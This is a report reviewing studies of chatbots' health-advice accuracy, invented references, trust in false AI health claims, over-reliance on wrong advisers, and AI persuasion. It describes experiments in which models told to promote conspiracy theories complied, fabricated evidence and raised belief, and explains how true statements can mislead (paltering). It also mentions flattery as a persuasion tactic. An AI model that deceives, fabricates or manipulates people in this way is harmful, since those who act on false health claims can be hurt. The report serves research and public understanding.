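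Few audits compare chatbots with doctors on the same questions, which makes the chatbots' error rates hard to interpret. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, a study of questions about weight-loss surgery, graders marked 17% of experts' answers as incorrect, compared with 5% of answers from chatbots, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama. None of the GPT answers was incorrect. The scoring probably favoured the chatbots, because graders could mark an answer incorrect for leaving out key information and busy experts tend to write less. About half of the chatbots' errors, and more than half of the experts', were potentially harmful or misleading.

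### What newer models have changed

OpenAI responded that the version of ChatGPT tested in Bean's trial is no longer in use. According to the blog Crooks and Liars (2026), a spokesperson said that current versions are significantly better at health questions and that many newer models make fewer errors in potentially urgent situations. The company based that claim on internal data.

Independent comparisons show uneven progress. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested an older and a newer model from each of four families. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 25 points more accurate overall than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 was about 5 points less accurate than Claude Sonnet 4, and GPT-5.4 was about 3 points less accurate than GPT-5. For emergencies alone, accuracy changed by no more than about 7 points in any family, or two cases out of 28.

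*Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) cites NOHARM, a benchmark of 100 clinical cases that draws on a panel of 29 physicians. The share of answers with potential for severe harm ranged from 8.9% for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, to 24.5% for Llama 4 Maverick, an older model. These rates apply only to the benchmark's cases, and most health questions are less risky, so Klaus and MacCarthy go too far in concluding that the best chatbot gives a potentially dangerous answer to almost one health question in ten. The gap between the two models is still large enough to matter to anyone choosing a chatbot.

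GPT-5.5 does well on routine questions. In *Performance evaluation of large language models in bladder cancer patient education Q&A*, it scored 2.63 out of 3 for agreement with medical guidelines, the highest of five chatbots. None of the 100 answers in that study contained harmful advice or contradicted the guidelines, though some chatbots left out important information. Readability has improved less. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, Ying, Zeng and colleagues (2026) put 11 common questions about a wrist injury to chatbots including ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that the answers were not transparent or readable enough.

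Chatbots' references show partial improvement more clearly. The researchers who asked about rosacea, a skin condition, found that ChatGPT-5.2 invented between 18% and 50% of its references and DeepSeek-V3.2 between 10% and 58%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. In July 2026, Liu, Jin and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5, all with web search, in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* They used questions from 20 new reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that collects and assesses medical trials. On average, about 73% of the studies the chatbots cited were ones Cochrane's reviewers had also considered, so those studies exist and are relevant.

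But the chatbots missed many of the studies the reviewers relied on. GPT-5.5 cited 63% of them, Claude Sonnet 5 cited 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 17%. They found slightly fewer when a patient asked than when a researcher did, and were more likely to find large trials than small ones. The chatbots' conclusions may still be right, since large trials usually deserve more weight. The researchers had also told the chatbots not to use existing reviews, which a careful doctor would consult first. They measured which studies the chatbots cited and did not check whether the advice was right.

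None of these tests of 2026 models involved members of the public, repeated Tiller's provocative questions or used ChatGPT Health itself. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks but consider it unclear whether users will benefit. In their study, Llama 3 named a relevant condition in 99.2% of cases when it had all the facts, yet its users did worse than people with a search engine. More medical knowledge could hardly have helped those users, but better questions from the chatbot might have. In Fraile Navarro's study, Gemini 3 Flash asked the patient a question in 52% of its prose answers and Claude Opus 4.6 in 17%.

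## When people believe false health claims from an AI

People can usually tell true health claims from false ones better than chance, but they find false claims more credible in a chatbot conversation than in a news article. Few people find out from experience which of a chatbot's answers were wrong. A chatbot instructed to argue for a falsehood can be about as persuasive as one that argues against it. Much of this evidence concerns subjects other than health, and most participants were students or members of paid online panels.

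### Credibility at first reading

Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, showed 405 Polish adults four short health texts. Two correctly stated that soaking the feet in warm water can help reduce a fever and that vitamin C supplements do not prevent infections. The other two were false. One promoted urine therapy, and the other claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure need no medication. Each participant saw all four texts as screenshots of either an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post, and rated their credibility from 1 (definitely not credible) to 5 (definitely credible).

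| Format | True claims | False claims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.0 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.5 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.4 |

The format did not significantly affect ratings of true claims, but readers found false claims more credible in a chat and more credible still in a forum. The average rating of false claims stayed below the neutral midpoint of 3, however, so readers tended to doubt them. People who often used chatbots rated the false chatbot answers about the same as other people did.

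The larger effect for forum posts suggests that the cause is something chats and forums share, such as a conversational style, rather than AI itself. The screenshots also differed in other ways, as the article had a photograph and the forum post came from a username that suggested medical expertise. No participants saw the claims as plain text, so the experiment cannot show whether the chat made false claims more believable or the article made readers more critical.

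Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 142 people health information written either by professionals or by a language model, and labelled it as human or AI work regardless of who had written it. Participants trusted the model's text more than the professionals', but they trusted text labelled "human" more than text labelled "AI". People may therefore say they prefer human advice and still find a chatbot's prose more convincing.

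A larger American experiment also found that people rated health advice higher when it was attributed to a human. For *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg asked 1,502 adults in July 2025 to judge the same advice, attributed to a licensed nurse, a specially trained "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. On a five-point scale, participants rated the advice 3.53 when it was attributed to the human nurse, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT.

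Whether the advice matched common sense affected ratings about as much as who gave it. Participants rated intuitive advice at 3.46 and counterintuitive advice at 3.12, and the gap was wider for chest discomfort than for diet. For chest discomfort, the intuitive advice was to seek emergency care, and the counterintuitive advice was to treat acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely. The researchers considered both versions accurate, so they did not test belief in false claims. But readers who judge advice by whether it sounds right will probably also accept false advice that sounds right.

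Landrum and colleagues found that people who were sceptical of medicine, for instance because they felt they understood their health better than most doctors, rated the AI nurse as somewhat more competent than other people did (a correlation of 0.18). They also report that sceptics saw the human nurse as less competent, but that correlation was only −0.08 and could be due to chance.

Readers can take into account that a text comes from an AI only if they can recognise AI writing, and the evidence on whether they can is weak. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues, 2026), 99 Polish students each read one of three GPT-4 dialogues about exercise and mental health. An AI's involvement was recognised by 69.7% of those who read the accurate dialogue, 48.5% of those who read a moderately pseudoscientific one, which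 claimed among other things that exercise "detoxifies the brain", and 66.7% of those who read a strongly pseudoscientific one. The differences were not statistically significant, and with 33 students in each group, the gap between the highest and lowest rates amounts to seven people. The results therefore do not establish that people associate AI with accuracy and mistake plausible nonsense for human writing.

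The students were much better at judging the content. They rated the credibility of the accurate dialogue at 5.3 out of 7, against 3.7 and 3.4 for the pseudoscientific ones. Students who were more open to being wrong about health rated the pseudoscientific dialogues lower, but not the accurate one. However, the students were not significantly less willing to share the pseudoscience.

### Repeated use and over-reliance

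People who ask a chatbot about health every week might learn how far to believe it. If they don't, they are likely to over-rely on it, following its advice more often than its accuracy justifies. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with reasoning questions on subjects such as physics, probability and logic.

In the experiment most directly relevant to over-reliance, students answered 30 questions, rated their confidence, and then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, it argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. In the fifth, it always argued for a wrong answer to a question that the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and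 others did not.

| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Students persuaded in the fifth, with feedback | Students persuaded in the fifth, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who got feedback became much warier of an adviser that had been wrong. Without feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong persuaded 48% of students to give up a correct answer, while the one that had always been right persuaded 38%. With 97 students, that gap could easily be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that a bad adviser is more persuasive. It does suggest that students without feedback did not trust the adviser less after four wrong answers. When Jones and colleagues ran a similar experiment on questions where students were unsure of their answers, the figures without feedback were 90% for the adviser that had always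 been right and 89% for the one that had always been wrong.

The students noticed some of the errors. When students without feedback disagreed with the adviser early on, they accepted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. They often rejected a false answer, but did not become more sceptical of the adviser's next one. Feedback did not fully solve the problem. After an adviser had been wrong four times, students who were unsure of their answers rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them still followed its advice on the last question.

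In a later experiment with adults recruited online, OpenAI's GPT-5 persuaded people in 83% of conversations, compared with 65% for human advisers. The gap was already there in the first conversation, so people did not need time to build up trust in the adviser. Nearly all of those who talked to GPT-5 guessed that it was an AI.

In real life, people rarely get the kind of feedback that helped the students. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask chatbots about things they do not already know, which makes errors hard to spot. The outcome may also come late, have several possible causes or never become clear. These problems are all common in health.

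People who act on a false health claim may not notice that it was wrong. For example, someone might believe that most people with high blood pressure need no medication and stop taking their tablets. High blood pressure usually has no symptoms, so they may feel no worse, or even better if the tablets had side effects. The stroke that the tablets might have prevented could come years later, or never. Someone who takes a useless supplement for a cold will probably recover within days and may credit the supplement. A parent who doesn't have their child given the MMR vaccine will most likely see no measles that year, because most other children are vaccinated.

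People can quickly test some advice, such as which cream will relieve an itch. In an emergency, they may soon find out that the advice was wrong, but too late for that to help. A doctor could correct the chatbot's advice, but many people who ask AI about their health never follow up with one.

### When a model argues for a falsehood

Someone who sets up a chatbot can instruct it to persuade people of false claims, though a chatbot's mistakes are not usually attempts to persuade. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such instructions in four experiments with 3,996 American adults.

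Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose ratings fell between 25 and 75 and randomly assigned each of them to a conversation with a model that argued either for or against the theory. In three of the four experiments, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. The conversations typically lasted five to ten minutes, after which participants rated the theory again.

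| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against | Claims supporting the theory that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard version | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only true claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
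| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

When GPT-4o had no instruction to be truthful, its arguments for conspiracy theories raised belief about as much as its arguments against them lowered it. OpenAI's standard safeguards made little difference, since the ordinary version argued for the theories almost as readily as the version without safeguards. In an extreme case, one participant's confidence that the government controls behaviour through chemicals sprayed from aircraft rose from 49% to 99% after a conversation with standard GPT-4o.

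The averages don't show that large shifts toward the truth were more common than large shifts away from it. In the experiment with safeguards removed, 16% of participants moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Arguments for a theory tended to make many people slightly more inclined to believe it, while arguments against it led a smaller number to drop it almost entirely.

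When told to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 tried to do so in only 21% of conversations and argued against the theory in most of the rest. Belief fell by 14 points as a result. Three other newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, complied with the same instructions between 88% and 97% of the time. This difference suggests that a company can build a capable model that mostly refuses to mislead people in this way, though the companies have all released newer models since.

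#### Trust in the AI after it has misled someone

Participants did not lose trust in AI after a model misled them. In the experiment with safeguards removed, general trust in systems such as ChatGPT rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the model argued for a theory and by 0.37 after it argued against one. Participants also rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger, more informative and less adversarial. This is likely in part because they had chosen theories they found partly believable, so a model arguing for the theory was agreeing with them.

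The difference in trust between the two groups was small, and in the experiment with standard GPT-4o it fell just short of statistical significance. The paper is also inconsistent about the difference, since one sentence pooling all four experiments reports a trust advantage for the model that argued against the theories. The finding that trust rose in both groups is better supported, and it means that a person's growing trust in a chatbot is poor evidence of its honesty.

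#### What reversed or reduced the effect

An immediate correction more than reversed the harm. The researchers told participants that the AI might have used false information, then a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims one by one. In the experiment with safeguards removed, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. A patient who read a false answer would rarely get such a correction, because someone would have to know about the conversation, admit the deception and answer every claim within minutes. The experiments did not test whether a doctor's general reassurance weeks later would work as well.

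Telling the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments also helped, cutting the rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.6. The model remained almost as good at arguing against the theories.

The instruction seems to have worked in two ways. In about 15% of conversations, GPT-4o did not argue for the theory, often because the accurate facts it presented pointed against it, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, the model argued for the theory as instructed, but its effect was only 64% of the standard model's, or roughly 8 points instead of 11.9. Costello and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to the first mechanism. Their figures suggest that weaker arguments contributed at least as much, since they account for the drop from 11.9 to 8 points, and the conversations in which the model did not comply account only for the further drop to 4.6.

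Belief still rose by 4.6 points because a model can mislead people with true statements, a practice known as paltering. It can emphasise suggestive facts and leave out the context that would explain them. For example, a model could accurately say that autism diagnoses have risen, that children get several vaccines before the age at which doctors usually diagnose autism, and that some parents noticed changes soon after an injection. A reader might falsely conclude that vaccines cause autism, even though each statement is true. Checking individual claims would therefore miss some health misinformation.

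Participants were much less willing to spread the theories than to believe them. In the experiment with the four newer models, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. When a model argued against a theory, the proportion who would post in support of it fell by about 24 percentage points. When a model argued for a theory, the proportion rose by at most 9 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. These results are reassuring about the spread of false beliefs online, but less so about health, because a person can act on a false belief, such as by stopping a medicine, without telling anyone.

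### The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy

Companies and sellers have reasons to make a chatbot more persuasive even when they do not intend it to lie. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that making a chatbot more persuasive can make it less accurate. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, each instructed to change the person's mind.

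The most effective instruction was to provide plenty of facts and evidence. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. But only 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to provide facts, compared with 78% when it had other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 one, and its share of accurate claims was about 13 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the most persuasive options would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of the model's claims would be inaccurate.

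The inaccurate claims do not seem to have made the models persuasive. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasiveness depended on the number of claims that looked like facts, and a model that makes more of these claims appears to get more of them wrong. The truthful version of GPT-4o argued against conspiracy theories nearly as well as the unrestricted one, which also suggests that a model can persuade people without giving up accuracy.

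Conversation also persuaded people more than a written message did. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a conversation than in a 200-word text, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. If these results apply to health, a seller who now uses a video of a fake doctor could persuade more people with a chatbot that answers viewers' questions, without knowing much about each viewer.

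### From conspiracy theories to health

Many of the people whom health misinformation could influence are undecided, like the participants in the conspiracy experiments and the people in KFF's malleable middle. Some health myths are also conspiracy theories. The claim that vaccines cause autism, for example, often comes with the claim that drug companies and health agencies are hiding the evidence. The same method of persuasion should work for health claims, because a person can't check a dozen claims about vaccine ingredients during a conversation any more than a dozen claims about the Moon landing.

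The size of the effect is less likely to carry over. The gap in belief between people who heard arguments for a theory and people who heard arguments against it ranged from 18 points for a supposed cover-up at Area 51 to 39 points for the idea that the 9/11 attacks were an "inside job". The gap for health myths could fall inside or outside that range.

People can also check health claims against sources they don't have for conspiracy theories. Most still ask a doctor about their health, and what happens in their own bodies sometimes contradicts what they have read. The stakes are also higher, which might make people more careful, or frightened enough to accept any answer that offers hope.

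The most important difference is that ordinary chatbots are not instructed to promote falsehoods. In the audit by Tiller and colleagues, chatbots did better on vaccines than on any other subject, so a parent who asks a mainstream chatbot about the autism claim is unlikely to meet the kind of argument that Costello and colleagues tested. The parent could meet it in a chatbot set up by a campaigner or supplement seller. A milder version can occur when a chatbot simply agrees with a worried user. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues analysed, flattery was the tactic most consistently associated with success, but they did not vary it experimentally, so they cannot say that it caused people to agree.

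Direct evidence on harmful health decisions is missing for ethical reasons. Researchers can test chatbots that encourage vaccination, but an ethics committee would be very unlikely to approve a trial of one that discourages it. Researchers therefore have to infer the harm from studies on other topics and from ratings of belief.

### Paid participants and patients

These experiments may reveal little about how patients would respond. The participants were mostly students or paid volunteers, they talked to an AI because a researcher asked them to, and moving a slider had no consequences for them. Patients have a personal question, are often worried, and may live with the consequences of the answer.

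Some of these differences probably make the experiments overstate the effect. Jones and colleagues paid nothing for correct answers, so their students had little reason to think hard. Most of the experiments measured belief immediately afterwards, but the change fades. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. They also doubt that many people would hold long political discussions with an AI outside a survey, though this applies less to health, which many people already ask chatbots about.

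Other differences could make the effect larger among patients. The consent form in the conspiracy experiments warned that the information might be inaccurate, and the students in the reasoning experiments read that the adviser might not always be correct. A patient who opens a familiar app usually sees only a standard line that the chatbot can make mistakes. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in the conspiracy experiments, and KFF found that people who use AI for health trust it much more than others do. However, frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, so experience may offer some protection.

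The trial by Bean and colleagues also showed that people do not accept everything a chatbot tells them. The models in that trial listed several possibilities without arguing for any of them, which is closer to an ordinary health conversation than an exchange with a model instructed to persuade.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a more recent set of experiments, found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising company at getting people to give real money to the charity Save the Children. This weakens the objection that moving a slider costs nothing. Giving money is still a much smaller step than refusing a vaccine or stopping a treatment, and the people who gave had agreed to take part in a study.

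The same researchers compared AI with champion debaters on political questions and found that the AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more. The main reason seems to be that it could supply more information. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. A doctor with a few minutes per patient could not match the AI's volume either. But the human persuaders in these experiments were strangers typing messages, and a doctor the patient knows and trusts might persuade in ways they could not.

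## Whether false claims lower trust or distrust comes first

A chatbot or a fake video can convince people that a false health claim is true, but researchers know less about whether it also lowers their trust in doctors and health agencies. Experiments with older kinds of misinformation suggest that false accusations can lower trust in institutions. Surveys that follow the same people over time suggest that distrust also makes people more willing to accept false claims. The evidence on AI is thin. An October 2026 review by Baydili and colleagues found a marked lack of studies linking AI-generated misinformation to lasting changes in behaviour or to clinical harm.

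### Why AI users are more likely to believe vaccine myths

KFF's *People Without a Trusted Health Care Provider Are More Likely to Endorse* (2026) reports the share of 2,480 US adults polled in May 2026 who leaned towards the myth that the MMR vaccine is a proven cause of autism, calling it either probably or definitely true. This figure most often prompts the question of whether false claims lower trust or distrust comes first.

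| Comparison | Leaned towards the myth | Leaned towards the myth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for health information | 35% of weekly users | 20% of never-users | 15 points |
| Social media for health information | 37% of weekly users | 16% of never-users | 21 points |
| A trusted health care provider | 39% of people without one | 24% of people with one | 15 points |

KFF found a similar pattern for most of the other vaccine myths in the poll. The differences held after statistical controls, but the listed controls do not include trust in medicine, so the differences could still arise if distrustful people use AI more.

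An invented example shows how far this kind of selection could go. Suppose that chatbots' answers change nobody's mind. Suppose also that 45% of people who distrust medicine believe the myth, compared with 15% of people who trust it, whatever sources they use. If two-thirds of weekly AI users are distrustful but only one-sixth of never-users are, the rates of belief are:

- weekly users: (2/3 × 45%) + (1/3 × 15%) = 35%
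- never-users: (1/6 × 45%) + (5/6 × 15%) = 20%

These are exactly the percentages in the poll, and in the example AI has no effect at all.

The example works only if weekly users are four times as likely as never-users to be distrustful, which is very strong selection. If half of weekly users and a third of never-users were distrustful, selection would explain only 5 points of the 15-point gap. Lacking a trusted provider cannot explain the whole gap by itself. People without one are 15 points likelier to lean towards the myth, so every weekly AI user would have to lack one and every never-user would have to have one. But the question about having a trusted provider captures only part of distrust, because someone can trust their family doctor and still think that the CDC hides vaccine injuries.

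People who turn to social media or AI for health information almost certainly differ in some ways beforehand from those who don't. Among people who use social media for health information, 42% told KFF that not having a regular provider, or not being able to afford one, was at least a minor reason. Even if AI caused the entire 15-point gap in belief between weekly users and never-users, weekly use would have raised the national rate of belief by only about 3 points, because weekly users are 20% of adults.

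### False claims that accuse an institution

A false claim can most plausibly lower trust in medical institutions when it also implies wrongdoing. The myth that the MMR vaccine causes autism, for example, implies wrongdoing by the doctors and agencies that recommend it. The claim that vitamin C prevents colds does not imply any wrongdoing, and might affect trust only when a doctor contradicts it.

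Experiments with conspiracy theories support this mechanism. Merva, Šrol and Čavojová (2025), in *Institutional Distrust*, describe a 2016 study by Kim and Cao in which people who watched a video about the Moon landing conspiracy theory trusted the government less, both immediately afterwards and two weeks later. They also cite work by Pummerer and colleagues in which exposure to unfounded claims about COVID-19 lowered trust in institutions. Because the researchers decided who saw the false claims, existing distrust cannot explain the difference.

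Neither experiment used AI content, and trust in government is different from trust in a doctor or hospital. Accepting one myth also doesn't usually mean rejecting medicine as a whole. Only 8% of adults in the KFF poll leaned towards believing all four vaccine myths.

### Fake doctors whom viewers find out about

A video of a fake doctor exploits trust in medicine as long as viewers believe it, so people who trust doctors may be the easiest to fool. *Trust in institutions and misinformation susceptibility both independently explain vaccine skepticism*, a 2025 study, cites emerging research that trust can make people more susceptible to misleading claims that seem to come from trusted sources.

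Viewers could lose trust when they learn that a video was fake. Someone who bought a probiotic on the advice of the fake Taylor-Robinson might blame TikTok or the seller, and might also ignore the next video of a real professor. Legal scholars Chesney and Citron describe a related effect, the liar's dividend, in which a dishonest person can dismiss genuine evidence as fake once people know that convincing fakes exist.

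The closest experimental evidence is about news. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* (Malkoç, 2026) cites an experiment in which deepfakes more often left people uncertain than deceived them, and the uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media. In another study it cites, listeners judged a cloned voice to be the same as the real person's about 80% of the time, and correctly recognised a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time, so some caution is warranted, such as doubting an unfamiliar doctor on TikTok. People may also carry that doubt into the consulting room, where it is not sensible, but this is still a hypothesis.

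### Chatbots that contradict the doctor

In *When AI Disagrees*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested more directly what happens when an AI disagrees with a physician. They recruited 135 US adults for an online session about stress with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex concluded that cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that works on patterns of thought and behaviour, would suit the participant. It then offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed.

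When CareBot disagreed with the doctor, participants saw more medical uncertainty, and those who saw more uncertainty trusted the doctor less. When it agreed, they found the recommendation more credible but thought the doctor was lazier. Penn State's own account of the study, *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, instead links disagreement to perceived laziness. The paper's abstract is the more reliable source. In either version, a doctor who openly consults an AI risks being seen less favorably.

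According to Penn State, the effects appeared only among participants who found Dr. Alex more human-like. Disagreement created the most uncertainty among those who thought machines were more accurate and objective than people. The researchers suggest that a doctor can limit the damage by explaining why the AI might differ, for instance because its data came mostly from white, Western patients.

The experiment shows that disagreement can raise doubts, but it is weak evidence about how those doubts affect trust. Chen and colleagues randomized whether participants encountered disagreement, not how uncertain they felt, so the link between uncertainty and trust is a correlation. The sample was small, and the doctor was a chatbot that was new to the participants. The doctor also offered the second opinion, whereas many patients ask a chatbot at home and bring its answer to the appointment.

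It may be hard to change such patients' minds. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI tool for skin conditions. Persuasive explanations made lay people more likely to trust the tool whether or not it was right. When the tool is wrong, a doctor has to diagnose the problem and correct the answer that the patient already believes.

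Evidence from real patients is more encouraging. For *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ding and Wang (2026) interviewed 48 Chinese adults who had asked AI about their symptoms, then surveyed 546 others in January 2026. Most interviewees said AI had maintained or strengthened their trust in physicians. One with stomach pain had feared a viral infection, but found the doctor more believable after both the doctor and AI attributed the pain to recent meals. Others used AI after a short appointment to understand why the doctor had ordered a test or prescribed a drug, and some became less suspicious that their treatment was unnecessary.

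In the survey, people who reported that AI had agreed with their doctor, or had helped them understand the diagnosis, trusted physicians more. The associations were modest. On five-point scales, one extra point of reported agreement corresponded to 0.15 points more trust, and one extra point of reported understanding to 0.20 points more. People who rate everything generously would produce the same pattern. Ding and Wang surveyed only people who had seen a health professional in the previous six months, which excluded anyone who had lost trust and stopped going.

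One interview shows the opposite effect. An AI suggested that a patient's radiating pain could be shingles. A physician saw no rash and recommended a breast examination, which found nothing. A second physician confirmed that shingles could cause such pain, and the patient trusted the first physician less. If the first physician had overlooked a real possibility, some of the lost trust was warranted. The patient still went to a doctor for confirmation and treatment.

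The effect on trust therefore depends on how often chatbots contradict doctors, who turns out to be right, and how the doctor responds. Many patients don't tell their doctor they used AI, so the doctor can't respond. One participant hid it because "I was worried he'd think I didn't trust him". Those who mentioned it generally got fuller explanations.

### Hospitals and doctors that use AI themselves

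Patients might blame a hospital if its own AI tool gave them a wrong answer. The most relevant experiment tested the effect of mentioning AI use, not of AI errors. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a physician whose description either said they used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment, or did not mention AI. The average trustworthiness rating was 3.88 when AI was not mentioned and between 3.61 and 3.66 when it was. Ratings of competence and empathy were also lower when AI was mentioned, as was willingness to book an appointment.

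The drop for a doctor who used AI only for administration was about as large as the others, so participants were probably reacting to AI in general rather than to the risk of a misdiagnosis. A hospital whose AI tool made a mistake might already have less goodwill, but the experiment did not measure how much more it would lose. Doctors who overrule AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit, according to research reported in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026). This legal risk is separate from public trust, but it might push doctors to follow a tool they think is wrong.

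### Doubt about everything

AI could also lower trust without convincing anyone of a particular falsehood. Nan describes how large amounts of conflicting information can confuse people about what is true, so that they disengage or fall back on rules of thumb. Edelman recorded a widespread fall in confidence about finding health answers, which would fit this account.

Malkoç uses a survey of 5,041 US adults to support the idea that false claims lower trust. Those who reported encountering substantial health misinformation on social media had 1.66 times the odds of low trust in the health care system. If 20% of other people had low trust, about 29% of those who reported substantial misinformation would. Distrust could easily produce this association, because someone who distrusts the CDC may count its accurate posts as misinformation.

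### What happens when researchers follow the same people

Repeated surveys of the same people can help show whether belief in false claims or distrust came first. The most detailed evidence comes from Slovakia, where researchers questioned a group of adults about COVID-19 in October 2021, summer 2022 and spring 2023.

Merva and colleagues used these data to test whether false beliefs in one survey predicted trust in the next, after allowing for earlier trust, and whether trust predicted later beliefs in the same way. Their measure of trust in experts covered doctors, other health professionals and the Slovak Academy of Sciences. Conspiracy and pseudoscientific beliefs predicted later distrust of experts more strongly than distrust predicted later beliefs. The results for trust in government were mixed. Low trust predicted later conspiracy beliefs more strongly than the reverse between the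 first two surveys, but conspiracy beliefs were the stronger predictor between the last two.

This method can mislead if people differ in some lasting way. Someone who has always been suspicious of authority will tend to score low on trust and high on conspiracy beliefs in every survey. Each score is an imperfect measure of that suspicion, so the earlier belief score helps predict later trust even if trust and conspiracy beliefs don't affect each other.

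Adamus, Šrol and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal analysis shows possible distinct patterns of associations between conspiracy beliefs*, reanalysed the Slovak data with a model that separates people's usual levels of institutional trust and conspiracy belief from changes around those levels. The usual levels had a very strong negative correlation (−0.79). The links between changes within individuals were much less consistent. Lower trust in 2021 preceded a rise in conspiracy beliefs by summer 2022, but this pattern did not recur in the following period. A rise in conspiracy beliefs by summer 2022 preceded a fall in trust by spring 2023, but this pattern did not appear in the earlier period.

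The reanalysis gives some support to both directions and suggests that lasting differences between people explain most of the link. It is an imperfect check on the result for doctors, because Adamus and colleagues averaged trust in doctors with trust in bodies such as the health ministry and the army. Between the first two surveys, average trust in experts fell from 6.50 to 6.03 out of 10 while average conspiracy and pseudoscientific beliefs hardly changed, so something other than a general rise in false beliefs must have lowered trust.

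### Malkoç's four layers

Malkoç proposes a theory of why AI might do more damage than earlier misinformation. The theory has four layers, each of which could lower people's resistance to the others.

| Layer | What AI makes possible | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Language | False claims in fluent medical terms, with invented references | People believe and follow them more than the same claims in everyday language |
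| Face and voice | Copies of real clinicians | Belief rises from text to an anonymous avatar to a recognised clinician, with the largest step at the end |
| Many sources at once | Websites, testimonials, profiles and videos that look independent, made within hours | Trust in the claim rises faster than the number of channels |
| Institutions | An environment full of convincing fakes | Repeated exposure lowers trust in clinicians and institutions, and people seek care less |

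The paper presents the theory as untested. Its main claim is that the layers together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects, but much of the evidence it cites does not address that claim. For the language layer, Malkoç cites the study by Omar and colleagues in which models accepted false claims in altered discharge notes. That study measured how easily models are misled, not how easily readers are.

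The prediction about many sources also needs a stricter test, one that compares the gain in trust per channel. Malkoç expects trust to rise more from two to four channels than from one to two. But going from two to four adds two channels and going from one to two adds only one, so this would happen even if every channel added the same amount.

### A rough estimate of the effect

The share of adults who stop trusting an institution because of a chatbot's false answers is roughly the share who use AI for health, multiplied by the share of users who receive a false answer that discredits the institution, the share of recipients who believe it, and the share of believers who then stop trusting the institution.

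In the middle case, suppose that 30% of adults use AI for health, 10% of these users get such an answer in a year, 25% of those who get one believe it, and 20% of believers stop trusting the institution. The first figure is close to the 29% of adults who told KFF that they use AI for health at least monthly. The share of adults who lose trust is then 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.0015, or 0.15 percentage points. That is 15 adults in every 10,000, too few for an ordinary poll to detect.

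The table varies one factor at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Factor | Range | Adults who stop trusting the institution |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI for health | 20% to 60% | 0.10 to 0.30 points |
| Receive a false answer | 5% to 50% | 0.08 to 0.75 points |
| Believe it | 10% to 50% | 0.06 to 0.30 points |
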